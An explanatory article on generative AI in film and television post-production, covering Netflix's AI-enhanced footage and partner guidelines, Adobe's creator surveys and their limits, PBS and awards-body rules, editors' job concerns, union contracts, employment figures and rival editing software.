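Large productions use generative AI. Gerut (2026) reports in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that Netflix's creative partners had used it on 300 titles by mid-July, mostly in post-production. They used it to enhance crowd scenes, historical battles and opening shots that establish a fictional world. One five-part documentary, *The American Experiment*, has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said this footage took half the time and money.

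Netflix gave these figures to investors while trying to persuade them that its spending was efficient. The count of 300 may include titles that used AI only for a small or temporary element, and Gerut doesn't name the software. The figures therefore don't contradict Simmons about what an editor will do with a button in Premiere, but they do suggest that a high-end series can contain generated pictures when the production has planned and approved them.

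### Do nine in ten creators grow faster with AI?

Adobe was more optimistic about demand in its September announcement, crediting creative AI with faster business or audience growth for "nearly nine in ten creators". The figure comes from Adobe's Creators' Toolkit Report, which the company summarises in *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026).

The polling company Harris surveyed more than 16,000 creators in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan, India and Australia in May 2026. Respondents had to publish digital content several times a month and earn income from it. The sample consisted of "social-first" creators, not people employed full-time in traditional creative jobs, so it left out most editors of network series.

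Of those who use creative AI or have tried it, 87 per cent said that it had accelerated the growth of their business or follower base. "Creative AI" covered tools from any company for images, video, audio and design, so someone whose only use of AI was making thumbnails with a rival's image generator could have said yes. By the time of the launch, the wording had changed from "say it has accelerated" to "accelerate", which presents an opinion as a measured effect.

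The large sample keeps random error small, but it doesn't correct for bias in who was surveyed or what they were asked. Nobody compared the respondents' income or follower counts with those of similar creators who avoided AI. A creator whose channel was growing anyway may credit a new tool for the growth. The survey would also have excluded people whose business failed if they no longer earned anything from their content.

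Other answers in the same survey suggest that speed is the main benefit. While 93 per cent said AI helps them produce content faster, only 40 per cent said AI-assisted content consistently performs better, and 57 per cent said the output typically needs moderate or extensive editing. Publishing more can help one creator gain followers, but if everyone does it, the gains may partly cancel out because creators compete for the same viewing time. Among creators who found it harder to stand out than a year earlier, 53 per cent blamed the volume of content.

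The apparent rise since the previous year may not be real. Net Influencer reported that in the 2025 edition, 86 per cent of creators used such tools and 76 per cent said AI had accelerated their growth. If the 76 per cent was a share of everyone surveyed, it equals about 88 per cent of the users, which would mean there was no rise.

Another Adobe survey, *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (June 2026), has more on professional editors. It covers nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. In the figures by profession, which appear to be for the United States, video professionals are roughly as enthusiastic about AI as photographers and designers, but more worried.

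| Profession | Excited about AI | Use AI daily | See it as an opportunity | See it as a threat to their profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video professionals | 51.6% | 37.6% | 40.9% | 25.8% |
| Photographers | 51.0% | 39.1% | 43.1% | 19.6% |
| Graphic designers | 53.7% | 40.9% | 43.1% | 22.0% |
| Illustrators and artists | 42.4% | 33.8% | 29.4% | 16.5% |

Adobe suggests that video professionals feel more threatened because they already see rapid advances in tools that automate editing. In Britain, 40 per cent of them were sceptical of AI or against it, the highest share of any group in the study. Creators who earn money from their work were the most enthusiastic, and 62.5 per cent of them were excited, compared with 50.1 per cent of creative professionals. The Toolkit Report therefore sampled the kind of people who, according to Adobe's evidence, like AI most.

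### When a client accepts a generated shot

Netflix gave its production partners written guidance on generative AI in August 2025, according to Parisi (2025), in *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*. Partners have to tell their Netflix contact about any intended use. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes five conditions under which that conversation may be enough:

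- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of protected material.
- The tools don't store, reuse or train on the production's inputs or outputs.
- The tools run in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and stays out of the final deliverables.
- AI doesn't replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

A partner who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these must ask Netflix for more guidance and may need written approval. Cartoon Brew noted that generated material in the final deliverables always needs written approval, even if it is only a prop or background art. A three-second cutaway of generated hands would therefore need approval.

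Even a placeholder made in Premiere may not pass the second condition, because Adobe stores prompts, reference images and results by default. Netflix also forbids partners to put its unreleased material into AI tools without explicit approval, so an editor would need approval to sample a frame from an unreleased episode with the eyedropper. An editor could describe the shot in words alone, but would still have to raise the storage issue. Netflix may have revised the guidance since 2025, so a production should ask for the current version.

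Factual programmes face a further difficulty, because viewers take the pictures as evidence. Netflix tells partners to avoid content that could make people believe in events that never happened. PBS (2025), the American public broadcaster, added a paragraph on generative AI to its editorial standards on 10 June 2025. The paragraph says that producers must never hand their editorial role to an AI.

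PBS's *Transparency*, which explains how to apply the standards, requires producers who are considering generative AI to discuss it with PBS and show how it would serve PBS's educational mission. Producers should label generated content when viewers need to know its origin to understand it. If a simulation of a real event could mislead viewers, the producer must identify it in words or make it obvious through its style. PBS says generative AI may not be appropriate in news programmes, except in reports about the technology.

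In the bakery film, a generated shot of hands shown while the baker describes a particular morning would look like footage from that morning. A producer working for PBS would probably have to caption it or use an obviously different style, such as animation. Either would draw attention to a shot meant to hide a cut, so a real photograph of the shop may work better.

### What the awards bodies allow

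A generated shot does not make a film ineligible for an Oscar. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* introduced the principle that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Voters were to consider how central a human was to the creative authorship.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences tightened its requirements for human acting and writing in its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). Only roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" can compete for acting awards, and screenplays must have human authors. The Academy can also ask a production for more information about how it used AI and who the human authors were. Its list of changes includes no new AI rule for editing or sound. Binns and Thomas (2026) stress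 that the Academy hasn't banned AI and leaves voters to judge whether humans directed the work.

The Golden Globes have a similar policy. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that using AI does not disqualify a film, programme or podcast made under human creative direction, but an AI-generated performance can't compete.

In 2025, the professional society Motion Picture Sound Editors set a much stricter rule for its Golden Reel Awards, excluding any project that uses generative AI to create elements of the final soundtrack, according to British Cinematographer's *MPSE bans generative AI sound from Golden Reel Award eligibility*. Screen Daily called the society the first Hollywood awards group to come out strongly against the technology. Under the rule, a single generated sound effect, such as a slap of dough, could make a whole film ineligible. Using the same sound in a rough cut would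 not affect the film's eligibility if someone replaced it before the final mix.

These rules make it useful to keep good records. Before delivery, an editor can use the AI badges to find the generated clips in a sequence. If the Academy or a broadcaster asks later, the saved prompts and reference frames can help show what a person decided and what a model added.

### The dispute over jobs

When Generate Soundscape entered public beta, ProVideo Coalition wrote that audio designers were sceptical of it, and remarked drily that companies always say such features aren't taking anyone's jobs. Sound editors had raised the same worry before. One veteran, quoted anonymously in Artdaily's *Will AI upend white collar work*, said that new AI programs let someone with almost no training press a few buttons and largely match what a sound editor used to achieve.

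The Motion Picture Editors Guild represents picture and sound editors and their assistants in the United States. Its technology committee assessed the risks to each occupation in 2023. *Facing the Future*, an article by Catoline in the Guild's magazine, reports that the committee rated dialogue editors at high risk because software can already remove noise and alter a voice. Music editors faced similar pressure from tools that analyse and shorten songs. Picture editors seemed safer because much of their work is interpreting what directors and producers want.

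The tools Adobe now sells most closely match the work of assistant editors. Catoline's list of tasks that AI could take over includes matching footage to the script, building stringouts and preparing material for the sound department. The Premiere assistant already builds stringouts. The committee thought such automation might free assistants to do more creative work with their editors, or might leave them with fewer colleagues and a lot of metadata to manage.

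Queen Mary University of London worked with the union Bectu to map workers' concerns in Britain. Participants named fewer paid hours for editors, ever-shorter deadlines and the disappearance of entry-level jobs. The effects of losing entry-level jobs could take years to show. Assistants learn how a film fits together partly by sorting its footage. A production that stops hiring them saves money now, but the industry later has fewer people ready to become editors.

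Adobe says it wants to remove the friction that slows editors down, not replace them. Knoblach told Pennington that the assistant does housekeeping and that "we are not trying to automate taste or artistic judgment." Adobe's June survey gives this some support. Among creative professionals who organise files as part of their work, only 22.5 per cent find this task very enjoyable and 17.7 per cent say it takes a great deal of creativity.

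Even a task that requires little taste can be somebody's job. Automatic sorting may let a freelancer who edits alone finish work earlier, but a production that employs an assistant to do the sorting may cut that job. Adobe's promise about taste addresses the freelancer's fear of losing control, but not the assistant's fear of losing work.

People outside the editing room may also lose work. Knoblach described a commercial with one missing shot and said the choices used to be to search Adobe Stock, abandon the idea or send a team to reshoot. Generating the shot takes a day's work from a camera crew if the production would otherwise have paid for a reshoot, but it takes work from nobody if the editor would have abandoned the idea.

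Sarandos makes the best economic case for optimism, arguing that Netflix will probably reinvest its savings in more programmes. More programmes would need more editors. But at half the cost per minute, Netflix would have to make twice as many of those minutes to spend the same amount on them, and some of the money could go to software instead of wages.

### What editors' contracts say

The Motion Picture Editors Guild does not tell its members to refuse AI. According to its *Emerging Technologies*, employers decide which systems to use, but an employee can ask to be consulted if time allows. An employer may not require anyone to write prompts that displace another employee covered by the agreement. If a studio asked a picture editor to generate all the effects that a sound editor would normally make, the picture editor could report it to the Guild.

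Guild members should get written consent before putting a production's material into an AI system. In return, the employer must defend them and cover the costs if someone sues over the system's use. This protection applies only to jobs under the relevant Guild agreements, but it is stronger for an editor than Adobe's indemnity, which has many exclusions.

The Motion Picture Editors Guild also asks members to report each AI tool they use on a project and whether they have had to do another department's work. It will use the reports to prepare for contract talks in 2027, and its *Contract 2027* lists a five-member committee on AI for the talks.

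Its parent union, IATSE, which represents film and theatre crews, is preparing too. According to Duke University, IATSE accepted AI in 2023 as a tool for members, as long as the technology doesn't lead to job losses. *IATSE Names Jillian Arnold Union's First-Ever Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer* (Manfredi, 2026) reported the creation of a post devoted to new technology in October. On 4 December, IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study AI's impact on entertainment workers.

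### What the employment figures show

Work is scarce. Duke University reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022. In February 2026, the Guild's magazine, CineMontage (2026), said many union members were still unemployed. In September, Guzman-Lopez (2026) reported on a California tax credit bill that could help editors, sound designers and other post-production workers. In Britain, Bectu (2025) found that nearly half of the television workers it surveyed were out of work in March 2025.

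Most of this decline came before Adobe's new tools reached the Premiere beta in July 2026, so they can't have caused it. Earlier AI software may have contributed, but there are other strong explanations. Bectu points to the lasting effects of the 2023 American strikes. A report commissioned by several Hollywood unions blames production moving abroad. It found that the share of television episodes from major American studios filmed at least partly in the United States fell from 96 to 70 per cent, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*.

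There is little evidence specific to post-production. Sound editor Matt Klimek told Catoline that bookings had fallen sharply for the mixers who record replacement dialogue. The spread of software that cleans up noisy speech could explain this, because actors do not need to re-record lines that are already usable. A shortage of productions could also explain it, and the Guild's committee cautioned that AI may not be the main cause of the slowdown. Comparing the hours that similar productions booked before and after adopting these tools would help separate the two explanations, but neither the unions' figures nor Adobe's surveys make that comparison.

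### Rival editing programs

Premiere's main competitors also have AI features, though many analyse or repair existing footage instead of generating new shots. Blackmagic Design's DaVinci Resolve 20, released in 2025, can assemble a rough timeline by matching transcribed footage to a script. It can also balance a sound mix automatically and fill blank areas of a frame from a text prompt. Catoline notes that Resolve, like Premiere, can lengthen or shorten a song.

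Avid's Media Composer, long a standard program for feature films and television series, has concentrated on helping editors find footage. Its ScriptSync AI lines up takes with the script, and PhraseFind AI searches footage for spoken words. A Premiere user might give this work to the AI Assistant in a chat, but Media Composer has a dedicated function for each task.

Apple added automatic captions and a tool for isolating a moving subject to Final Cut Pro in 2024. In early 2026, it added search by spoken words and by visual content, and beat detection for cutting to music.

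Of Premiere's rivals, CapCut has the most similar generative features, having added text-to-video generation by 2025. Its audience is the least similar, since ByteDance designed it mainly for social video. It therefore competes most directly for the users who Simmons expects will generate media all the time.

These features date from 2023 to early 2026, and the makers may have added generators or assistants since. Where a program does any AI processing also matters for client work. A tool that runs entirely on the editor's computer avoids the cloud storage question in Netflix's guidance, though a generated shot in the finished programme would still need approval.
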